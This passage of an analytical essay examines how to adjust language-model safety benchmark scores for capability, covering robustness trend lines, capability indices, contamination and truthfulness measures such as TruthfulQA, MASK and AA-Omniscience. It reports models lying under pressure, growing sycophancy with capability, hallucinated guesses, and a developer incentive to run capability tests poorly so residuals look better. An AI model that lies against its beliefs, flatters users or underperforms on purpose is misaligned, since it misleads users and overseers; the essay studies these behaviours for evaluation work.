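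Reasoning models' scores also depend on how much computation they may use per question. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) measures how far leading models deviate from a common trend. GPT-5.4's deviation was 7.8 percentage points higher at a high-compute setting than at its standard one, with the same weights. When the trend was fitted without one developer's models and then used to predict them, the average error ranged from 6.5% for OpenAI to 12.4% for Anthropic. A residual of a few points could therefore come from the compute setting or the mix of developers, though neither result directly tests whether reasoning models need their own line.

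Giving every model the same budget doesn't fully solve this. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), newer models often start solving tasks at smaller budgets, and their gains from more computation vary between benchmarks. The budget therefore affects the distances between models on the capability axis, as well as their scores.

The reversal between ImageNet and YFCC has a counterpart in language models. *Task Contamination* (2023) finds that OpenAI's davinci-002 did better than davinci-001 on datasets published before 2021 and worse on later ones. One proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice on a task before testing, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that on reasoning tasks the results then depend heavily on the practice material.

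Fang and colleagues settled much of the argument about CLIP by training models on the same photographs in different ways. Outsiders can't do this with commercial language models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which compares OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, acknowledges that it can't separate gains in capability from changes in post-training. The obvious substitute is to fit separate lines for base, chat and reasoning models, but each line is then fitted to fewer models, and seven were too few for Wang and colleagues to get the sign of a correlation right. Until each group has enough models, a capability-adjusted safety score should be reported under every plausible set of reference models, so that readers can see whether its sign depends on the choice.

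## Finding a capability axis for language models

Separate lines for base, chat and reasoning models are useful only if language models fall near lines at all. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments modelled on the image work. These experiments keep the task the same and change the source of the data.

### Reading comprehension on unfamiliar text

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) gives a model a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and the model must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. The usual score, F1, measures how much those words overlap with the answers that people chose. By 2020, researchers had competed on SQuAD for almost four years, which raised the same worry about overfitting as ImageNet had. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) therefore built four new test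 sets from new Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They followed SQuAD's original procedure each time, so only the source of the text changed, and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on all four sets.

| Source of the new text | Average drop in F1 | Slope of the line | *R²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
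| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves. Their scores dropped by only 0.1 points on the newspaper articles and about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, so bad questions can't explain most of the models' drop.

The looser fit on Amazon reviews is partly due to the choice of scale, since *R²* rises from 0.89 to 0.94 on probit axes. The effect of scale is clearer in individual models. The last column below gives the difference between the two scores after converting both to probit units.

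| | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop in points | Drop in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| The researchers | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

Four of the five models lose almost exactly the same amount in probit units, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers did. XLNet is the exception. With the usual loss it would have scored about 86 on Amazon reviews, so its residual is about −4. It also lost nearly ten points on the newspaper articles, far more than its close relative XLNet-123, and converting unusual punctuation to plain characters didn't fix the drop. A large residual can thus be specific to one trained model rather than common to its general design.

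*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* is a broader study of over 350 models and 15 shifted datasets, which include medical articles, film plots and English exams from China. On logit axes, models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD follow a roughly straight line. Changing the architecture or size didn't move models off this line, and neither did two training methods meant to increase robustness. Models that answered zero-shot, or after seeing a few examples in the prompt, were well above it. The best model prompted with examples did about as well on the shifted datasets as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored over ten points lower on SQuAD. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, effective robustness fell, much as it had for CLIP.

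Averaging over 15 datasets hides some exceptions. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with text from web searches, the line is flatter and most zero-shot models lose their advantage. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, scores rise quickly once a model passes about 70 on SQuAD, so the trend bends as it does for ImageNet-A.

### Lines between losses

Language models are trained on huge mixtures of text and then tested on tasks for which most of them had no dedicated training set, so there is no obvious ID test for the horizontal axis. One substitute is the *loss* on general text, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared this loss with the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models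 saved during training.

The two losses follow a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x is the loss on general text and L_y the loss on a benchmark's answers. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model could reach with the given training data, and K and κ come from the fit. If one subtracts E_x and E_y from the losses and takes logarithms, the curve becomes a straight line with slope κ. The logarithm therefore does the job that the probit scale does for accuracies. It even works where accuracy is useless. Mamba, a design quite different from the usual transformer, never rose above chance on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the answers still followed the curve.

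Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time, as the image researchers had done, and measured the area between the old curve and the new one. Changing the pretraining data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, gave 0.01, and changing the architecture, size, context length or optimiser settings gave 0.02 each. Most of the models they trained had about 420 million parameters or fewer, the ones they downloaded had up to 20 billion, and the tests didn't involve chat training. At least in this range, the pretraining data largely determine which line a model is on.

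This is a problem for anyone who wants a single axis for models from different developers, because each developer uses different data. For example, two of the Mamba models are the same size and have nearly equal average losses on general text (lower is better).

| Pretraining data | General text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

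Whether the model trained on FineWeb-Edu is more capable than the one trained on C4 depends on the test. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, while C4 is a broader web collection. The FineWeb-Edu model does far better on MMLU's exam questions, but the C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense.

### One number from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues avoid relying on any one test by combining twelve, covering common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and COPA), knowledge and logic (MMLU, MedQA, ARC-Challenge and LogiQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BBH). The method has four steps:

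1. Standardise each benchmark. Subtract the average over all models and divide by the standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the *first principal component*, the set of twelve weights that produces the most widely spread totals across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.
3. Multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up. The total is the model's capability score.
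4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, after turning the safety scores so that higher means safer. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

Suppose there are only two benchmarks and their scores correlate positively. Both weights are then 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both benchmarks gets a capability score of 1.41, while a model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second gets 0. If the correlation is 0.6, the capability score captures (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the total variance. The other 20% comes from differences between a model's two benchmark scores, which the capability score does not reflect.

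With the real benchmarks, the score captures 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. Among the chat models, it ranges from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Scores are meaningful only within their group, because adding or removing models changes the averages and the weights. Ren and colleagues scored base and chat models separately, and the order of models can differ between the two groups. Among base models, Llama-3 8B scores 0.43 and Qwen-1.5 72B scores 2.14, but among chat models Llama-3 8B is ahead, 1.10 to 0.76. Chat training may have changed what these models can do, or only how well they handle the test format.

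The remaining 29% of the variance among chat models is large enough to matter. Scores on MATH correlate with the capability score at only 61.5%, even though MATH is one of the benchmarks used to compute it. TruthfulQA, which is not used to compute the score, correlates with it more closely than four benchmarks that are: MATH, GSM8K, BBH and LAMBADA. Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA mostly measures capability, but some of the agreement may come from a shared format. Those four benchmarks require a model to produce the answer, while all the other benchmarks in the score are multiple choice, as is the version of TruthfulQA in this comparison.

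The thresholds for calling a correlation high or low are rules of thumb. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks is 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so Ren and colleagues consider a safety benchmark with a correlation near that level hard to distinguish from another capability test. They call a correlation low if it is below 40%. With 26 models, however, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%, so a benchmark just below the threshold may not have a lower true correlation than one well above it.

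Researchers also disagree about which tests belong on the capability axis. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was proposed for research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on problems the supervisors can't solve themselves. Ren and colleagues therefore test it as a safety benchmark and find a capabilities correlation of 77.7%. Wang and colleagues instead use it for the horizontal axis, as a measure of capability.

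### Training compute, a pair of tests and the Epoch index

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is an alternative measure of capability that requires no tests. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens used about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Ren and colleagues could estimate this for 21 of their 26 chat models. Among the base models, compute and capability scores give almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 96.5%. For most safety benchmarks, the correlation with compute is also close to the correlation with capability scores.

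Training compute has no ceiling, and a developer can't raise it by training for a benchmark. But most leading developers don't publish it, and it doesn't reflect data quality or how efficiently a developer uses computation. A developer that trains a better model with the same compute would get a positive residual on TruthfulQA simply because its model knows more than is typical for that amount of compute. Training compute is therefore a useful check on a score built from benchmarks, but I don't think it can replace one.

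Wang and colleagues use a much smaller set of tests, averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. They ran every model themselves on the same 500 MMLU and 198 GPQA questions, because developers' published scores can come from different prompts and settings. The resulting axis is more consistent but narrow. It has a rank correlation of only 0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks that require conversation and tool use. In a pilot, they had also tried a benchmark for calling software functions, but its scores depended mostly on following strict syntax.

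The choice between MMLU and GPQA as the capability axis matters. On R-Judge, one score averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records. Across the same 20 models, this score correlates at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. By the standards of Ren and colleagues, the MMLU correlation is slightly above the typical correlation between two capability tests, and the GPQA correlation is not far above the limit for "low".

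The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, handles models that have taken different tests. It uses a method from educational testing in which each model has one ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score is

expit(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

and the fit chooses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores match the observed ones. Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, they should score 95% and 98%, which are hard to tell apart. On one with difficulty 3.5, they should score 38% and 62%. Easy benchmarks can then place weak models and hard ones strong models on the same scale, provided that enough models have taken both.

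This makes the index better than a fixed set of twelve tests for tracking models over several years. But it still reduces every model to one number, so it has the same difficulty with a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in common sense.

### When the tests become too easy

Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier. Today's leading models score close to the maximum on several of the twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K and HellaSwag. Those benchmarks can no longer rank these models, and their effect on a combined score depends on how the scores are combined.

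When a capability score is a plain average of several tests, the differences between models come mostly from the few tests that still separate them. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in education, gives nine models a general capability score, from 68.0 for the weakest to 93.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Competition mathematics affects this score so much that two models can differ by about ten points almost entirely because of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Using the score as a horizontal axis would therefore adjust safety largely for skill at competition problems.

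Standardising the scores first gives every benchmark equal variance, but it also makes the tiny gaps between models on an easy benchmark, which are mostly due to chance, count as much as real gaps on a hard one.

A ceiling also makes the trend line hard to estimate. Six of the nine models in *ELBench* have overall scores too close to separate. Their general capability scores span only 7.0 points, while their safety scores span 19.5. Small errors in the capability scores can considerably change the slope of a line fitted over such a narrow range. Across all nine models, the correlation between safety and general capability is −0.35, but nine models are too few to establish even its sign.

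Replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones changes what the axis measures over time, so a model's residual from 2024 can't be compared with one from 2026 unless someone reruns the older models on the new tests.

### Leaked questions and practice

*Contamination* occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Robustness researchers mostly worried about its effect on the score under study. For a capability-adjusted safety score, contamination of the capability score on the horizontal axis also matters, and it has the opposite effect.

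The invented line from the first section predicts truthfulness as 0.9 × capability − 4, so a model with a capability score of 70 and a truthfulness score of 59 has a residual of zero. If leaked questions raise its capability score to 75, the line predicts 63.5, and the residual becomes −4.5. The model appears less truthful than expected for its capability, although its answers on the truthfulness test haven't changed. If most of the reference models have the same leak, the line moves to the right, and a model with clean training data gets a positive residual. Developers also have a perverse incentive to run the capability tests with a poor prompt or too little computation, because a lower capability score improves the residual.

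A second version of a test can reveal that the first leaked into a model's training data. SQuAD has a public development set and a hidden test set, and Miller, Krauth and colleagues found that models' scores on the two nearly match, falling close to a line. The three models that did not fall on the line had all trained directly on the development set. The check works because the other models fit the line so closely. It can't be used for a general capability score, because nobody has a hidden second version of all twelve benchmarks.

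Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe a subtler error that can occur without leaked questions, which they call training on the test task. If a developer trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice exam questions, none of them from MMLU, it will still do better on MMLU than an equally knowledgeable model that has seen few such questions. This is legitimate and may also make the model more useful, but it distorts the capability axis when some models have had much more practice than others. Their remedy, mentioned earlier, is to give every model the same practice before testing.

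The two Mamba models from earlier are a mild case. Training on educational text gave one of them a large lead on MMLU and none on HellaSwag. This model therefore needs a much higher safety score to reach the line when the capability axis is MMLU than when it is HellaSwag. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one kind of practice, but only if their formats differ.

### What a correlation describes and what a residual describes

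The capabilities correlation measures whether scores on a benchmark, such as TruthfulQA, rise with capability across a group of models. It does not show whether a particular model is more truthful than its capability would suggest. Effective robustness describes an individual model by comparing it with the line through the others.

A benchmark can therefore correlate highly with capabilities and still have interesting residuals. In the invented table of five models from the first section, truthfulness and capability had a rank correlation of 1, but two models were two points above the line and two were two points below. Ren and colleagues use their correlations to choose among benchmarks. They don't compute residuals for individual models, so using their axis for a capability-adjusted score extends their method.

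The correlation also depends on which models are included. Ren and colleagues included models with half a billion parameters and models with 180 billion. Suppose a safety score has an ordinary correlation of 0.81 with capability across such a wide range. If we keep only models whose capability scores have a third of the original spread, and the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.42. A company comparing only leading models could then report that the same benchmark barely tracks capability.

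Finally, rank correlations ignore the slope. Two safety tests can both have a correlation of 0.81 with capability even if each step in capability adds one point on the first and five on the second. The second is much easier to improve by building a more capable model, so Ren and colleagues warn most strongly about benchmarks with both a high correlation and a steep slope. Computing a residual requires the slope and a choice of scale for both axes, neither of which a rank correlation needs.

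### How loose the lines are

The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance that two scores share. TruthfulQA's rank correlation of 0.81 gives 0.66, so about a third of the variance in ranks is unexplained. For the tightest linear fits among image models, less than 1% of the variance is unexplained.

| Comparison | Measure of fit | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt test set | *R²* = 0.997 | 0.3% |
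| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | *R²* = 0.996 | 0.4% |
| SQuAD and new Wikipedia questions | *R²* = 0.99 | 1% |
| SQuAD and Amazon reviews, probit scale | *R²* = 0.94 | 6% |
| Capability score and TruthfulQA, chat models | rank correlation 0.81 | 34% |
| Two typical capability benchmarks | rank correlation 0.675 | 54% |
| Capability score and a benchmark at the "low" threshold | rank correlation 0.40 | 84% |

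The first four rows use scores and the last three use ranks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the gap is far too large to be explained by this difference. When a third of the variance in truthfulness rank is unexplained, predictions from capability are typically off by more than four places among 26 models. If the relation were as tight as the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the typical error would be about half a place.

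For image classifiers, ID accuracy accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so there were few possible explanations for a model that was clearly off the line, and researchers could test them one by one. For language models, the third of the variation in truthfulness ranks that capability doesn't explain could reflect many things besides honesty, such as the pretraining data, the format of the questions, practice on similar tests and errors in the capability score.

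MATH, one of the capability benchmarks, has a correlation of 61.5% with the capability score among chat models. The score therefore leaves more than 60% of the variance in MATH ranks unexplained, nearly twice as much as for TruthfulQA. Some models are much better at mathematics than expected from their capability score, and others are much worse, but these residuals are clearly not a safety property. A large residual on a safety test could also come from a missing skill, and we can't tell from its size whether it does.

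## Truthfulness

A residual on a truthfulness test is easier to interpret if the test measures only one thing, but many measure two or three. An answer is *accurate* if it is true and *honest* if it matches what the model believes, even if that belief is false. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the model doesn't know. Suppose a user asks what happens if you smash a mirror. A model that believes it brings seven years of bad luck, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. A model that doesn't believe this but says it to please a superstitious user is dishonest. A reply of "no comment" contains nothing false, but it tells us little about the model's knowledge or honesty.

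### TruthfulQA and its reversed trend

TruthfulQA mixes these quantities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They wanted to provoke *imitative falsehoods*, false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text. They expected larger models to repeat more of these falsehoods because larger models imitate their training text better.

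TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. It also rates whether each answer is informative. The table shows the paper's results for four sizes of GPT-3, plus a last column calculated from the two before it.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
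| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The paper's best-known finding was that the largest model was the least truthful. But the last column hardly changes. True but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% of all answers for the smallest model to 2.2% for the largest, which accounts for much of the decline in truthfulness. On the mirror question, for instance, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, which counts as true, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

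It can't all have come from that, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where empty answers are impossible. (No model did significantly better than guessing there, so I would not lean heavily on this result.)

The instructions in the prompt mattered more than model size. When Lin and colleagues told the largest GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, its share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Changing the prompt can thus add almost 38 points to a model's residual, nearly all of it through abstention.

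Three years later, larger models were no longer less truthful. Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 81.2% for chat models and 69.7% for base models, with slopes of 38.2 and 30.8. The slopes are presumably gains in accuracy over a capability axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They can't be points per unit of the original score, which spans more than 12 units among the chat models, because accuracy would then have to rise by more than 100 points. The chat models' slope is about a quarter steeper, though each group has its own capability scale.

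An old trend line would be badly wrong for newer models. A line through the four GPT-3 results falls by about six points for each tenfold increase in size, so it predicts 13% for a model ten times larger than the largest of the four. If that model scored 50%, its residual would be +37 points, and its developer could present ordinary progress as a breakthrough in truthfulness.

The reversal had begun before Ren and colleagues measured it. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that the largest models from three newer families were improving with size on the multiple-choice version. One was an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, its accuracy still fell with size. This is another reason to fit separate lines to models with different kinds of training, although the positive correlation among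 base models shows that chat training can't fully explain the reversal.

### Questions chosen against GPT-3

The choice of questions may have contributed to the reversal. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 filtered questions. They then wrote 380 unfiltered questions without testing them on the model. The table gives average truth scores out of 100, with the filtered scores calculated from the overall and unfiltered ones.

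| GPT-3 size (parameters) | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| 175 billion | 14.4 | 28.4 |

The largest model does much worse than the next largest on the filtered questions but slightly better on the unfiltered ones, so the filtering produced the last part of the decline. Even on the unfiltered questions, though, the largest model scores about nine points below the smallest. GPT-J, which comes from a different family and was not used in the filtering, also scores about ten points below the smallest model in its family on these questions.

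Smaller GPT-3 models beat the filter model on the filtered questions, because they had not picked up the same misconceptions or gave empty answers instead. Filtering therefore produces a dip at the filter model, unlike the bend on ImageNet-A, where classifiers weaker than the filter model score close to zero. Later models improve on the filter model's score partly by correctly answering questions that were on the test only because GPT-3 had failed them, which makes the new upward trend steeper than it would otherwise be.

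Reporting the unfiltered questions separately would reduce this problem but not remove it, since Lin and colleagues wrote them using what they had learned from GPT-3's failures. They did check that the wording wasn't the cause by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, such as asking about a white cat instead of a black one. Larger models did better on the edited questions.

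### The claim of a critical size

If truthfulness first falls and then rises with size, there may be a point at which the trend turns. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims to have found it. The study covers 63 base models from 16 families and compares TruthfulQA with HellaSwag, which it treats as a test of reasoning. For each step from one model size to the next within a family, Amin computes

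coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score.

Amin reports that the coupling between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag scores is negative for small models and positive for large ones in 14 families. A coupling of −0.3 means TruthfulQA falls by 0.3 points for each point gained on HellaSwag. The size at which the coupling becomes positive ranges from 0.12 billion parameters for the OPT models to 7 billion for Falcon. In families trained on carefully selected data, such as Phi, the coupling is never negative.

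The abstract gives a critical size of 3.5 billion parameters, but that figure comes only from the eight Pythia models. Its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the data hardly establish that the trend reverses within the family. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two tests across all eight models, so if TruthfulQA scores do rise in models above 3.5 billion parameters, they can't rise by much.

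The evidence presented as independent confirmation is weaker still. It consists of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which both score 31.1% on TruthfulQA. The coupling between them is therefore zero, which Amin takes as proof that OLMo is at the predicted boundary, but he used OLMo's own scores to set that boundary. With 817 questions, a score near 31% also has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so a true two-point difference between the models, in either direction, could easily go unnoticed.

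Amin argues that narrow models cause the conflict between reasoning and truthfulness. His evidence is that the conflict disappears when he divides both scores by the model's width (the length of the lists of numbers it computes with). But dividing two scores by a number that grows from model to model can make almost any pair rise and fall together. Suppose three models score 30, 40 and 50 on one test and 40, 35 and 30 on the other, a correlation of −1. If their widths are 1, 2 and 4, the divided scores are 30, 20 and 12.5 on the first test and 40, 17.5 and 7.5 on the second, and the correlation becomes +0.99. Amin acknowledges this danger and offers a separate experiment on the models' output layers, but it measures how similar internal representations are, not whether the answers are true.

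The claim is also hard to refute. Amin says that finding no change of sign in a family of five or more models, spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, would weaken it. The five Qwen3 models show no change of sign, but he attributes this to better training data, which he says moved the critical size below the smallest model. His evidence that the positive trend continues among the leading models is a correlation of +0.72 between a coding test and GPQA, neither of which tests truthfulness. Despite its title, the study doesn't measure lying, since TruthfulQA doesn't establish what a model believes.

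I think the reversal is real, because Lin and colleagues found one half of it and Ren and colleagues independently found the other. The evidence for a critical size is poor, but what matters for a trend line is that TruthfulQA scores can fall with capability within a family, as they do for Pythia, while rising across families. The larger Pythia models would look less and less truthful for their capability against a line fitted across families, but normal against a line fitted to Pythia alone.

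### Comparing statements with beliefs

A test of honesty has to establish what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a belief as the answer that a model consistently gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to answer otherwise. They wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable statement such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and tested them in three steps:

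1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a misleading press statement.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
3. Have another language model extract the claim from each answer, and compare the statement made under pressure with the belief.

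A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, so evasive answers and cases without a belief are not counted as lies. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, while accuracy compares the belief with the facts. The automatic verdicts agreed with human labelling in 86.4% of 150 checked cases. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time.

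Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation +87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). Part of this apparent tendency of more capable models to lie more comes from the scoring, because a weak model often has no consistent belief to contradict. Llama-3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of examples, the lowest rate of any model, but it was also explicitly honest in only 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was explicitly honest in 47.6%, the highest honesty rate of any model.

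Ren, Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the examples in which a model had no belief. The correlation weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they also used a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

Honesty appears to decline with size in at least one model family. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the explicitly honest share of clear statements fell from 48% at 3 billion parameters to 32% at 72 billion. But larger models don't always lie more, since Llama-3.1 405B lied less than the 70-billion-parameter version, 28.0% compared with 43.5%.

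Two interventions in the study also improved honesty without changing the model's size. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 points, and training its internal representations towards honesty raised it by 6.6. These gains correspond to relative robustness, τ, because they compare a model with an altered version of itself.

### Telling users what they want to hear

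*Sycophancy* is the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. Ren and colleagues scored models on sycophancy, with higher scores meaning safer, and found a correlation of −66.8% between these scores and capabilities among chat models. More capable models therefore tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation was almost the same among base models, at −65.6%, so chat training alone can't account for the trend.

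A weakness in the test could again explain part of this. A model must recognise which answer the user prefers before it can repeat that answer, so a weak model that answers more or less at random would not appear sycophantic. Developers have also had time since 2024 to train against sycophancy, so the line may have moved as much as TruthfulQA's did.

They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of propensities, what a model tends to do, may not. The pattern would fit truthfulness well, with TruthfulQA measuring knowledge and MASK and sycophancy tests measuring propensities. However, they warn that such distinctions do not replace measuring the correlation.

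### Knowing when not to answer

AA-Omniscience scores a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess separately, as accuracy and hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues found that a general intelligence index did not reliably predict a model's net score. For example, gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had a high hallucination rate, while the older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than several models with greater general ability.

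Models with similar knowledge also differed widely in how often they guessed. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy, and its net score of 4.8 implies a hallucination rate of about 49%.

The gap is larger among the newest models. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46.

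| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers, but where it fails, it usually gives a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon usually doesn't.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models at launch. But every model in that comparison attempted at least 42% of the questions.

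### Where a residual adds information

Of the measures discussed here, TruthfulQA is the most strongly related to capability, so its raw scores most need adjusting. A positive residual could reflect greater honesty, but it could also come from a prompt that encourages abstention, training data with fewer myths, or an outdated trend line. The residual is still useful for checking a developer's claim that a new model is more truthful. If it is near zero, greater capability is enough to explain the improvement.

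A residual is more informative for MASK. A straight line fitted to the 32 models in its full results, with MASK's own accuracy standing in for capability, is

predicted lying rate = 8.7 + 0.47 × accuracy,

with an *R²* of 0.49. Negative residuals are good here, because they mean fewer lies than expected.

| Model | Accuracy | Lying rate | Line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 47.4% | −20.8 |
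| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.1% | 28.0% | 42.7% | −14.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.1% | 19.5% | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% | 45.7% | −1.2 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 42.8% | +20.2 |

Ranking the 32 models by residual instead of lying rate alone changes the most honest model from Llama-3.2 1B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and removes most of the credit the 1B model got for having few beliefs. Some of the line's slope is an artefact, because a model without a belief can't be accurate or be caught lying. But this artefact can't explain the 41-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, since both have beliefs about most of the facts. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the line should not serve as a baseline for current ones.

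For sycophancy, where scores fall as capability rises, a residual can show whether a developer has counteracted the trend. But using it also lowers the standard for capable models, because a model that flatters users as much as its capability predicts gets a residual of zero. The raw score is more useful for choosing a model.

The hallucination rate needs little adjustment as long as accuracy is reported next to it. If capability doesn't predict the rate, subtracting a trend line removes little more than a constant. The net score is different because it includes knowledge by construction. If c is accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as shares, the net score is 100 × [c − (1 − c)h]. For a typical hallucination rate h̄, the residual from the net score expected at the same accuracy is

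100 × (1 − c)(h̄ − h).

With h̄ set to 50% for illustration, Gemini 4 Carbon has a residual of about +16 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −6. The factor 1 − c makes the residual shrink as a model learns more, even if the model is just as likely to guess when it can't answer correctly. The hallucination rate doesn't have this flaw, so it is the better measure of abstention.

Using a general capability index instead of accuracy would cause another problem. Version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis intelligence index includes AA-Omniscience as one of its ten tests. A model that learns to abstain therefore also raises its capability score, which raises the net score that the line predicts for it.

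## Calibration

Counting abstentions treats a model's confidence as all or nothing. A model can also attach a probability to each answer, and it is *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often it is right. Ren and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is unusual among safety properties because simple algebra can remove most of the credit for accuracy from the score, without a trend line.

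### Splitting the Brier score

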